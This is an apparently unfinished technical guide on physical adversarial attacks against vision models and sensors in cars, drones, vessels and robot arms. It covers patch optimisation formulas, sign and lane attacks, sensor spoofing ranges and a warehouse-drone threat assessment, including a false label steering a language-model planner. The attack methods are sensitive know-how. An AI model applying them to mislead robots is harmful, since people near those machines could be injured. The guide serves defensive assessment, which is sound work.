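# Adversarial attacks on drones, boats and robot arms: what carries over from cars and how to defend each

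## Environmental attacks and what they achieved against road vehicles

An environmental attack changes the scene around a robot, or the signals that reach its sensors, without breaking into its software. The attacker might put stickers on a sign, lay a printed sheet on a road, shine a light into a camera or broadcast a false satellite signal. The software runs as written, but the robot does the wrong thing because it misperceives its surroundings. In principle, any machine that steers by cameras or radio signals is vulnerable, including drones, boats and robot arms. Researchers have mostly studied cars, though, so anyone judging the danger to another kind of robot has to start from evidence about driving.

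### How a printed pattern misleads a vision model

A vision model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns pixel values into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. During training, engineers adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs fit a large set of labelled pictures. An attacker uses much the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. The attacker computes how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker (this is the gradient), adjusts every pixel slightly to make a wrong answer more likely, and repeats.

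*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, represents an adversarial image as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is a disturbance too small for a person to notice. In its example, a standard classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a robin with 98% confidence, but mislabelled it after each pixel was changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

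An attack of that sort needs control over every pixel, which an attacker outside the camera doesn't have. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, allowed the change to be visible and confined it to one region of the image. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well. Their explanation is that a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns to label the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They expected a weaker effect on an object detector, which draws a box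 around each object separately, because the patch would get a false label but detection of the other objects would be unaffected.

A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working once the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they called expectation over transformation. The attacker optimises the average result over many simulated views:

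$$\arg\max_{x'} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \Big)$$

Here $x$ is the object's original surface pattern and $x'$ is the altered one. A transformation $t$ is one simulated view, with its own rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error, and $T$ is the distribution the computer samples views from. The image a camera would record is $t(x')$. $P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to $\hat{y}$, the label the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over views. The second term penalizes visible changes, where $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step the computer samples a new batch of views, computes the gradient through all of them and shifts the pattern in the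 direction that improves the objective on average.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface optimised to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another incorrect object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It gave a printed baseball the target label in 59 of 100. They also found that attacks generally need larger alterations to work across a wider range of views.

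Brown and colleagues adapted the formula for patches:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, and $\hat{p}$ is the best one found. $x$ now stands for a background image drawn from a collection $X$, $l$ for a position in that image drawn from a distribution $L$, and $A$ for the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Because the average also runs over backgrounds and positions, one patch can work in scenes the attacker never saw. The penalty term is no longer needed because the patch may look like anything.

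### What the attacker knows, and three meanings of "transfer"

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access must work from the model's outputs alone, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it carries over. Guo and colleagues place grey-box access in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. The turtle and the toaster sticker on the banana table were both white-box results.

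The literature uses "transfer" in different senses, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about how dangerous these attacks are. Model transfer means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Physical transfer means that an attack that works on digital images still works after someone prints or builds it and a real sensor captures it. Platform transfer means that an attack method developed for one kind of machine, such as a car, also works on another, such as a drone.

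Success at model transfer or physical transfer is little evidence that an attack will achieve the other, or both at once. In digital tests, Brown and colleagues' patches fooled a model that was left out of the optimisation, and their printed sticker fooled a model they had used to compute it. When they pointed a third-party phone app at a printed patch, which required both kinds of transfer, the attack worked only if the patch filled a significant part of the image. An attack on a commercial robot normally requires both as well.

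### The stop sign and the dirty road

The best-known road result comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed a set of black and white stickers for a real stop sign to make a classifier output "Speed Limit 45". The classifier gave that output for every still photograph taken from 5 to 40 feet away, and for 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a car approaching at up to 20 mph. It labelled a clean sign correctly in every sampled frame.

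This experiment did not test a driving system. The camera was a smartphone, the researchers had built the classifier themselves and had white-box access to it, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With a looser, partly random crop, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to about 70%. A car needs a detector to find the sign first. A reply published the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the finding in its title, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposed its own attack, repeated the point about the detectors of that time. However, Eykholt and colleagues had already extended their method to a detector by the time they finished revising their paper.

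The second founding result was an attack on automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) targeted the version in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their patch lies on the road surface, resembles a dirty repair, and makes the vision model detect bent lane lines. Their goal was to make the car leave its lane in under 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. Across 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average.

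A car's first steering error changes what its camera captures next, so Sato and colleagues had to simulate the car's motion as well as its view. Their method succeeded in all scenarios with the longest patch they compared and in 66% with the shortest. Ordinary expectation over transformation, applied to single frames, succeeded in half the scenarios with the longest patch and in none with the shortest.

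In the 80 scenarios, the patch existed only as pixels added to recorded video. Sato and colleagues also printed the patch on paper at 1:12 scale and placed it in front of a stationary OpenPilot camera. The system decided to steer 24.5° to the left, compared with a predicted 23.4°. In a separate test, they drove a real Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 runs without its automatic emergency braking engaging. That road had no patch on it, and the steering errors came from a simulated attack trace injected at the lane model's output. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a physical patch against a moving car, citing safety and the lack of a private test track. Patches transferred among three generations of OpenPilot's lane model 63% of the time on average.

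### Attacks on driving in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, gives strong reason not to take laboratory success rates at face value. The researchers rebuilt three published sign-hiding attacks, including the 2017 stickers, and tried them on four car models from best-selling brands. The attacks were meant to stop the car from displaying a stop sign or a 25 mph limit when the driver needed it. The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, with three runs each. Every run failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two, both of which targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for black-box transfer in the original papers.

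Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is a major cause. After detecting a sign for as little as a second, three of the four cars remembered it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published success rates of 50% to 90% on this basis, the rates fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The arithmetic is sound, but memory explains the road test less well, because the one car without it resisted all six combinations tried on it, and the car that fell to two of them had it. Poor transfer between models probably explains much of the result. The cars also moved at only 5 mph, in bright afternoon sun, so the test provides little evidence about other conditions.

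Patch research has since focused on model transfer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise one patch against two detectors at once and keep rebalancing the weight of each, so that the pattern exploits weaknesses the two share. They then test it on a third detector that played no part in the optimisation, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding, placing and labelling objects. On a large public image set, the third detector scored 32 with the patch over each object, 52 with a plain white patch in the same place and 57 with a grey one. Covering the middle of an object with anything makes it harder to detect, but the pattern itself lowered the score by about 20 points more than the white patch did, which shows that the attack transfers between models in digital images. For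 the printed version, Zhu and colleagues show photographs of missed cars and people and describe the success rates as high, but they give no figures, so its physical transfer remains hard to judge.

Other work attacks models that turn camera images directly into a planned path, with no separate sign reader or lane finder to target. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches added to recorded drives mainly caused frontal collisions. In the drive examined most closely, they never made the car leave the road or drive against the lane direction. One planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes this to the limits of a single all-purpose patch, since the same planner did much worse when the attacker could alter the digital image freely.

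*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leads a driverless car to a destination the attacker chooses while the car continues to drive normally. An attacking car stays in front of the victim with a screen on its back. Beforehand, the attacker computes a small set of patches to show on the screen, each of which biases the victim's steering by a different amount. On the road, a rear-facing camera tracks how the victim responds, and the attacking car switches patches to correct any drift from the planned route. In simulation, each of two driving models came within a few metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack was less reliable on longer routes, with both models led successfully on 10 of the 13 routes with three intersections. When one route was tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in three, two with heavy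 rain and one with low sun glinting off the attacking car.

The headline figures come from attacks in which the attacker has the victim's model weights or a close equivalent. To test black-box access, Sun and colleagues computed patches on one driving model and tried them on two others with the same type of image-processing network; the victims covered between 79% and 100% of four hijack routes. This is closer to attacking a car after a software update than attacking one from an unknown maker. The physical test used toy-sized cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The victim was set to drive straight ahead, and the patches turned its wheels left and right as intended, by 10° to 20° on average. This is decent evidence that a displayed patch can steer a small real vehicle through a real camera, but there is no evidence yet of a hijacked route outside simulation. Neither this team nor Zhu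 and colleagues tested a commercial car.

### Features of the road that these attacks rely on

None of these road experiments tested whether the attacks transfer to drones, vessels or robot arms. Eykholt and colleagues remark that some of the physical conditions they studied also apply to drones and robots, but they do not elaborate. The experiments do show how much the attacks benefited from the road setting.

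Road signs are standardized, so the same stop sign stands at thousands of crossings and appears often in public image collections. An attacker can therefore prepare at home against a known object and a known set of labels. Wang and colleagues trained their substitute models for speed-limit signs on such a collection.

Cars also follow predictable paths. Sato and colleagues assumed a victim travelling at the speed limit with a clear road ahead, and an attacker who had driven the same stretch beforehand to record what the camera would capture. Their patch still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car's position differed from the forecast by a metre on average, and a car that strays much further has already left its lane. Sun and colleagues likewise prepared their patches from a map and street-level images of the town.

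The relevant cameras face forward from a nearly constant height, so a sign or a lead car appears roughly upright and grows as the car approaches. Lane-centring software also crops the image to the strip of road where the patch lies. $T$ in the formula above is therefore narrow, which generally allows a smaller alteration.

Viewing distances are also short. The still photographs of the stop sign were taken from at most 40 feet (about 12 metres) away, and the attacking car in *Beyond Crash* kept roughly the same distance. At that range a patch covers many pixels.

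The road scene is also open to the public. Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs partly because an attacker with no way into a vehicle's systems can still alter the objects it depends on. To place a road patch, an attacker needs a few minutes on an empty street and people who can pass for a work crew. The lead-car attack requires even less, since vehicles with advertising screens on the back are already in traffic and anyone may drive in front of another car.

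## Listing what an attacker can reach: other robots compared with cars

Standard signs, predictable paths, short viewing distances and public access all helped the attacks on cars. A drone or a robot arm may share some of these features and lack others. An assessor finds out which by listing the robot's attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can first make something the robot relies on untrustworthy.

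### Five questions for each input

The easiest way to start listing what an attacker can reach is to draw a diagram of the system. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) did this for a ground robot that gets its plans from a large language model. They drew each component as a box and each flow of data as an arrow, then put one boundary around the planning server and another around the robot. They examined every arrow that crosses a boundary, because that is where the system begins to rely on data from outside. An environmental attack can enter through two of the six crossings they found: the robot's own sensors and a separate camera that watches the workspace. Someone thinking only about the robot could easily forget the camera. This was a desk analysis, so although it is a good guide to where to look, it is weak evidence about which attacks would work.

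For each input on the drawing, the assessor answers five questions:

1. Who can alter it?
2. From what distance?
3. For how long?
4. What independent evidence does the robot have?
5. Which action depends on it?

A list of possible attackers should name actual people, such as passers-by, cleaners or suppliers. Nagaraja and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach, which varies widely. Inserting hardware between a camera and its computer requires prolonged access to the robot, while putting up a patch or shining a light only requires access to a place the robot will see.

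The **distance** from which an attacker can reach a robot depends heavily on the sensor. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey by Xu, Han and colleagues, collected figures from published attacks. Researchers spoofed satellite positioning from 40 metres away, radar from 26 metres and ultrasonic distance sensors from at most 2 metres. They also used sound to disturb an inertial measurement unit (IMU), the motion sensor that keeps a drone level, from nearly 38 metres. Costs ranged from under $100 for a printed sticker to over $10,000 for radar equipment. These figures come from particular experiments and are several years old, so it's safer to treat the distances as lower bounds on an attacker's range.

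**Duration.** An assessor needs to know how long the attacker must be present and how long the robot must be fooled. A sticker keeps working after the attacker leaves, but a false satellite signal lasts only while someone transmits it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey, grades an error by whether it appears in a single frame, in several frames unreliably, or in every frame. Two experts grade each attack separately and then compare their grades, and an attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames can't get the top grade for duration. Duration matters in one of the survey's cases, where a laser adds false points to the data of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Making a false car appear less than 5 metres ahead is hard against modern lidars, but if the attacker keeps up a moving false car at medium range for many frames, the victim's software may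 predict a collision and brake hard.

Two sensors count as independent evidence here only if the attacker has to do something extra to fool the second one. Two cameras that see the same patch therefore count as one piece of evidence. Sensors of different kinds can also depend on each other in ways that are hard to spot. Some cars use their satellite position to correct distortions in lidar data, and Xu and colleagues describe an attack that hid objects from the lidar's detection software by falsifying only the position.

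**Action.** An input that doesn't affect the robot's movement can go at the bottom of the list, although an attack on it may still cause other harm, such as a false stock count.

### Classing an attack by the first boundary it breaks

A single attack can affect most of the boxes on the drawing. A patch changes what the camera model reports, then the plan, then the movement, so people can reasonably classify it under any of the three. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025), a survey of robots that find their way by sight and instructions, divides attacks into physical and model-based ones. It discusses the same laser attack under both headings, because the laser acts on the scene but the attackers used machine learning to aim it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the target component, stage, mechanism, access and effect of each attack. This is more informative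 but doesn't settle where a defender should look first.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, propose a rule that does. They class an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks, meaning the earliest point at which the attacker acts directly on something in the system and makes it untrustworthy. They write an attack as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

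where $B_0$ is that first boundary, $M$ the technical method, $P$ the sequence of components the error then passes through and $E$ the final effect. Only $B_0$ determines the class. If someone trains a hidden flaw into a model and later triggers it with an object on a table, the attack belongs to the model's supply chain, even though the trigger arrives through the camera.

The survey groups twelve attack surfaces into five layers. The numbers below show how many of its 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026, fall under each surface. A record can fall under several surfaces.

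- **Before deployment:** models, training data and suppliers (16 attacks, 12 defences).
- **Incoming information:** user instructions (15, 8); memory and retrieved documents (2, 2); signs and text in the scene that the robot reads correctly (10, 5); cameras and other sensors (29, 20); the robot's estimate of the world, including its own position and joint angles (4, 8).
- **Decisions:** internal reasoning (12, 10); task planning (17, 22); the action interface, where a decision becomes a command the robot can execute (29, 46).
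- **Infrastructure:** networks and connecting software (6, 2); messages from other robots (4, 4).
- **Execution:** direct control of motion or shutdown (5, 18).

Most environmental attacks fall under either scene text or sensors, and the distinction affects the defence. Better vision would help a robot that sees a cup where there is only a patch, but not one that correctly reads a printed instruction and obeys it, because its fault is giving the sign the authority of its user. The boundary is not always clear, since a camera records a printed patch as faithfully as a sign. A workable test is whether a person looking at the same picture would read it as the robot does. If so, the attack belongs under scene text, and otherwise under sensors. False radio signals can be sorted in a similar way. A false satellite signal corrupts a sensor's input, whereas writing a false position into the robot's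 software attacks its estimate of the world. A false message over AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course, is harder to classify. The receiver decodes it correctly, so it probably fits best under messages from other robots.

Perception and the action interface are tied as the most common labels among attacks, each appearing in half the records. The action count largely shows where attacks end up, rather than how often attackers enter there. In the survey's coding table, at least 14 records carry both labels and none carries the action label alone. Many of the records with both labels are patches that enter through a camera and cause a wrong movement.

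Defences also concentrate on the action interface, which 46 of the 61 cover. Liu and colleagues see the appeal of checking a command just before the robot moves, but warn that the check may rely on the same false picture of the world that produced the command. They also warn that the number of papers on an attack surface doesn't measure its danger. For example, only four of their attack records concern the robot's estimate of the world, including its position, partly because their collection centres on robots run by large pretrained models and leaves out most conventional work on satellite spoofing.

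### Seven paths from a sensor to an action

Knowing the entry point isn't enough to answer the fifth question, about which action depends on the input. The survey by Xu and colleagues, which is more useful for this, reviews 71 papers on sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal or scene that passes as real, and traces how the error reaches the motors.

In their model, a robot uses its sensor readings to estimate two things: its own state, such as position and speed, and the state of its surroundings. It has a long-term plan, such as a route, and makes immediate decisions, such as braking. A controller turns these into movement. An error can travel through this system along seven paths:

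1. **Own state to controller.** False IMU readings destabilize a drone and bring it down.
2. **Own state to immediate decision.** A drone wrongly places itself in a no-fly zone and lands.
3. **Own state to long-term plan.** Small, continuous shifts in satellite position lead a car to the wrong destination.
4. **Surroundings to immediate decision.** A car detects an obstacle that doesn't exist and brakes hard.
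5. **Surroundings to long-term plan.** A hidden voice command gives a car a new destination.
6. **Own motion, then surroundings.** False IMU readings trigger needless image stabilization, which blurs the picture, and the car misidentifies an object.
7. **Own position, then surroundings.** A car with a false position looks for its traffic light in the wrong part of the image and obeys another one.

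In paths 6 and 7, the error goes around the loop twice because the robot's mistake about itself changes what it perceives next. Only three of the reviewed works had explored such attacks. These paths are also why a robot can have two sensors and still lack independent evidence.

Xu and colleagues then divided the paths further into 44 routes, each running from a particular sensor through particular software functions to the controls. Combining these routes with spoofing techniques gave them 103 attack vectors. Earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of these, and nobody had considered the other 77. Those 77 are combinations that fit the diagram, not proven attacks. Xu and colleagues thought most would be easy to achieve by adapting known techniques. For the doubtful ones, they built two prototypes and tested them on recorded driving data and mapping software, not on a moving robot. The count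 is from 2022, so others may have demonstrated some of the 77 since.

The model covers cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, the driverless carriers that move goods around factories and warehouses. Most of the evidence within that scope is about cars, which are the target in 38 of 48 attack papers. The model does not cover vessels or robot arms. It also leaves out end-to-end policies, in which a single model turns sensor data directly into commands, because Xu and colleagues judged them not ready for commercial use at the time. Zhang and colleagues also excluded these policies in 2025.

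The paths still make sense for a ship with a false position (path 3) or an arm that misjudges where a part lies (path 4), but only by analogy, so the 103 vectors are not a valid count for either. The paths are harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written task directly into robot movements. Such a model may have no separate plan to inspect, in which case the assessor can record only its inputs and the robot's movements.

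### Five kinds of robot side by side

The table below applies the questions to five kinds of robot. The car row describes a well-equipped robotaxi because Waymo (2024) has published the sensor list for its sixth-generation system: 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of microphones. Waymo has since cleared the system for driverless service, according to Highways News in *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Many cars have far fewer sensors. For example, the lane-centring system that Sato and colleagues attacked used a camera to find its lane.

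The drone's safe states come from *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, part of the documentation for PX4, a widely used open-source flight control system. For assembly-line arms, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two standards. ISO 10218 belongs to a tradition of guarding against hardware failures and software faults, and ISO/TS 15066 limits the force, pressure and energy of contact between a robot and a person.

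"Measure" and "check" mark entries that depend on the individual machine. The lower rows have many of these because the surveys of sensor attacks leave out vessels and arms. The sensors listed for the vessel are ones that ships commonly carry, for comparison with what is on board. The column on who controls the scene is a judgement about typical sites.

| Robot | Main sensors | Usual viewing distance | Who controls the scene | How fast the loop must react | Independent sensors | Safe state |
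|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Cameras, lidar, radar, microphones (Waymo) | Up to 500 m (Waymo); stop-sign stickers tested up to 12 m (Eykholt and colleagues) | Anyone on a public road | Within a second: simulated cars left their lane in 0.9 s or less on average (Sato and colleagues) | Lidar and radar alongside cameras (Waymo) | Driver takes over, if there is one, after about 2.5 s (Sato and colleagues) |
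| Drone | IMU, satellite positioning outdoors, often camera or lidar (Zhang and colleagues) | Measure: depends on height and task | Outdoors, anyone near the route; indoors, the site's operator | 400 times a second to stay level, 100–250 to follow a path (Zhang and colleagues) | Camera or lidar can check motion, if fitted (Zhang and colleagues) | Hold, return, land, disarm or terminate (PX4) |
| Vessel | Check: satellite positioning, AIS, radar, cameras | Measure | Anyone on the water or with a transmitter in range | Measure: time needed to turn or stop | Check whether radar or cameras can confirm position and AIS reports | Check: a boat drifts when its engine stops |
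| Learning-driven arm | Cameras and joint sensors (Liu and colleagues) | Measure from camera to work surface | The site's operator, and whoever supplies the objects | Measure: one image may set a whole series of movements (Liu and colleagues) | Joint sensors give the arm's pose, but cannot confirm what is on the table | Emergency stop independent of the model, advised for risky tests (Liu and colleagues) |
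| Assembly-line arm | Check: a preprogrammed arm may have no camera | Measure | The factory and its parts suppliers | Measure on the production line | Check: sensors in fixtures or on the gripper | Check the stop function; contact limits under ISO/TS 15066 (Feng and colleagues) |

The robotaxi is less protected against a patch than its number of sensors suggests. All 13 cameras might see the same printed sign, but lidar and radar help because they measure something else. The sensors also have different natural weaknesses. Waymo (2026) describes its radar as working in rain and snow, when cameras perform poorly. These are the company's own claims about performance, and neither post reports a test against a deliberate attack.

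A drone's control rates are much faster than any in the car row. The rate of 400 times a second, or once every 2.5 milliseconds, applies to the loop that uses IMU data to keep the aircraft level. An attack on that loop could take effect before any slower check has finished. A patch seen by the camera, however, usually acts through the slower path-following loop, which leaves more time to notice that something is wrong.

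The clearest difference between cars and arms is access. An attacker who can stick something on a road sign at night can't usually walk into a factory, but may still reach an arm through the objects that enter from outside every day. An arm that handles parcels, for example, has to process close-up images of surfaces that strangers have printed. The contact limits for assembly-line arms are useful here because they apply whatever caused the wrong movement, as long as the attacker can't also change the limits.

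### Working the list through for a warehouse drone

Suppose a small drone flies along the aisles of a warehouse at night, photographing the racks and reading pallet labels. It uses a camera to work out its position, an IMU to stay level and an ultrasonic sensor to keep its distance from the racks. It has a radio link to a ground station and runs PX4.

**Satellite positioning** comes off the list first because walls block the signal and indoor robots have to navigate by other means, as Xu and colleagues note. The assessor should still confirm that the drone has no active receiver. If it has one and the software accepts its readings, an attacker transmitting inside the building would have no real signal to compete with.

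**The camera's view of the racks** is the most exposed input. Staff, cleaners and contractors can all put a pattern in an aisle, and a supplier can print one on a carton without entering the building. The camera would see the pattern from a few metres at most, because the aisle is narrow, and for only a few seconds per flight. But the carton might stay for weeks, so an attack that usually fails would get many attempts. The IMU offers some independent evidence. It can reveal a sudden jump in position but is poor at catching slow drift, because its own errors add up over time. The ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the nearest rack but can't identify the aisle. The drone steers between racks, so a false position could cause a collision.

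**The IMU** is harder to reach because the attacker needs a loud sound source within range while the drone is flying. In daytime somebody would hear it, but at night the building may be empty. The camera can show that the drone isn't tilting, but probably not soon enough to help a loop that runs every 2.5 milliseconds. This attack is path 1, and it could make the drone fall.

**The ultrasonic sensor** has the shortest attack range, since researchers have spoofed such sensors only from within about 2 metres. An attacker would have to hide a device on a rack, and it would affect the drone only as it passed. The camera can partly check the sensor's readings. A false obstacle would probably make the drone stop, which is a nuisance but less dangerous than failing to detect a rack.

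The risk from **the pallet labels** depends on what the software does with them. If the drone only records the text, a false label corrupts the stock count but does not affect the drone's movement. If a language model reads the labels and can change the route, an attacker can use a false label to steer the drone. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, that attack enters through scene text. The assessor can find out which case applies by asking the software's supplier whether text from the camera ever reaches the planner.

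**The radio link** belongs on the list, even though it isn't a sensor, because losing it triggers a safe state. The owner can set PX4 to hold position, return, land, disarm or terminate when the link fails. If several failures coincide, the system takes the most severe of the configured actions, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. Return mode flies the drone to its home position, so it works only if the drone knows its current position. Xu and colleagues cite an attack in which a false position sent a commercial drone to the wrong place after it entered return-to-home mode. The warehouse drone gets its position from its camera, so an attacker who had already misled the camera could block the link and make the drone fly home along a false route.

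The assessor should therefore test the camera first, with return mode switched on, and the IMU second. Before either test, the assessor needs to measure how large a carton looks to the camera from the middle of the aisle and how long it stays in view.

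## Checking whether a printed attack survives the robot's view

A printed attack can carry over to another platform only if enough of its pattern reaches the sensor, so this is the first thing to test. An attacker computes the patch as a grid of coloured squares, and the camera records it as another, usually much coarser, grid. If a whole block of squares falls within one camera pixel, the sensor averages them and loses the detail, even if the pattern worked well on a screen. An assessor can check this with a tape measure and the camera's data sheet.

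### Counting the pixels across a pattern

Suppose a camera looks straight at a flat wall from a distance $d$, with a horizontal field of view of angle $\theta$. The stretch of wall that fits in the image is $2d\tan(\theta/2)$ wide. The camera divides that stretch among its $W$ columns of pixels, so each pixel covers a width of

$$g = \frac{2d\tan(\theta/2)}{W}$$

A pattern of width $s$ on the wall therefore spans

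$$n = \frac{s}{g} = \frac{sW}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Doubling the distance halves the count, and doubling the size of the pattern or the number of pixel columns doubles it. A zoom lens narrows $\theta$, which also raises the count.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the same limit as a property of the pattern. They studied decals for vehicle roofs, seen by a drone from almost directly above. Their band limit is

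$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of squares (texels) along one side of the digital pattern, so $\rho$ is the number of texels per camera pixel. With $R = 256$, $s = 2.0$ m and $g = 0.056$ m per pixel, $\rho$ is 7.17. Each pixel averages a block about seven texels wide and seven high, and about 36 pixels cross the decal. A camera needs at least two pixels to record a light stripe next to a dark one, so stripes much narrower than 5.6 cm merge into a single tone. An attacker can't get around this with a finer digital file. Raising $R$ raises $\rho$ by the same factor and leaves the count at 36.

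The four cases below are illustrations, not experiments. They all assume a 60-degree camera and a pattern that faces it squarely.

| Illustration | Image width (pixels) | Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels across the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m road sign | 1,920 | 20 m | 1.2 cm | about 62 |
| 2 m roof decal | 1,920 | 93 m | 5.6 cm | about 36 |
| 1 m hull panel | 1,920 | 500 m | 30 cm | about 3 |
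| 10 cm card under a wrist camera | 640 | 0.4 m | 0.7 mm | about 139 |

The decal's distance is the distance at which this camera matches the published scale of 0.056 m per pixel. Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated camera with a wider view (84 degrees) and fewer pixels (1,280), so it reached the same scale at about 40 m. Altitude alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a drone can see a pattern.

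Because the small card is so close, it gets more than twice as many pixels as the road sign, even from a much cheaper camera. On this test alone, a robot arm is an easier target than a car. The carton in the warehouse aisle also passes easily. If it is 40 cm wide and 1.5 m from the drone's camera, it spans over 400 pixels at the higher resolution. A patterned umbrella might also pass in front of a drone that follows people at a few metres.

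The hull panel fails the check because it spans only three pixels by three, too few to show a computed pattern. A larger patch on the same ship could still pass, since a painted stretch of hull 20 m long would span about 67 pixels at the same distance. For hull patches, the assessor should therefore enter the size of the largest surface an attacker could cover.

The relevant pixel count is at the model's input, where it may be lower than at the sensor. For example, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels before running their detector. If a robot's software shrinks a 1,920-pixel image to 640, the road sign drops from 62 pixels to 21. Other software cuts a large image into tiles, which preserves the count. The assessor may have to ask the supplier which method the robot uses.

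### How many pixels are enough

There is no fixed threshold, but Shrestha and colleagues provide useful figures from a simulated city. They placed their 2 m decal on three vehicles they had not used to optimise it. They then ran a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle and to which they had white-box access. They counted an attack as a success if the model located the vehicle in the clean image but not with the decal on it. The pixel counts below come from applying the formula to their camera.

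| Altitude, camera pointing nearly straight down | Approximate pixels across the decal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 | 4% |

An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect on this model at any height, so the attack's successes came from the computed pattern. Each row is based on only 55 to 68 images of three vehicles, and other models may have quite different limits. Still, the steep fall in success suggests that an attack can go from dangerous to nearly useless when a drone doubles its height.

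The number of pixels an attacker needs also depends on how many different views the pattern has to work in. In a separate test on 24 images, the printable decal, which had to work on every vehicle, succeeded in 42%. When the researchers computed a new printable pattern for each image, all of them succeeded. They call this an upper bound, not an attack, because they tested each pattern on the same image they fitted it to and did not simulate printing. Still, a camera over a fixed workstation has a narrow range of views (the $T$ in expectation over transformation), so an attacker may need fewer pixels there than against a drone that circles its target.

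### Losses that the count leaves out

**Angle.** A pattern viewed at an angle looks squashed in one direction. In the same simulation, the attack succeeded in 29% of images taken within 10 degrees of vertical, 7% at 30 to 40 degrees and none beyond 60. Geometry explains only part of the drop. At 35 degrees and the same altitude, the camera is 22% further away and the roof looks foreshortened, so the decal covers a little over half as many pixels as from directly overhead, yet success fell by about three-quarters. The researchers had optimised the decal only for views within 8 degrees of vertical, so an attacker who planned for slanted views might do better.

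A vehicle moving at 10 m/s past a camera travels 10 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. At 5.6 cm per pixel, that blurs the pattern across nearly two pixels. The simulated camera stood still, so the success rates above include no motion blur.

**Glare, spray and occlusion.** Sunlight reflecting off a glossy print can wash out its colours, and anything between the pattern and the camera can hide part of it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes both problems in footage of a Jeep in the Californian desert, where bright sun caused glare, the wheels threw up dust, and trees partly covered the vehicle. At sea, spray could have much the same effect as the dust, and droplets on the lens would also blur the image. None of the overhead studies covers spray or droplets, so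 an assessor has to test their effects on the water.

An assessor shouldn't count any of these losses as protection, because they can also make the robot miss the real object. For example, spray that hides a patch from the camera may also hide a buoy.

### Colours a printer can reproduce

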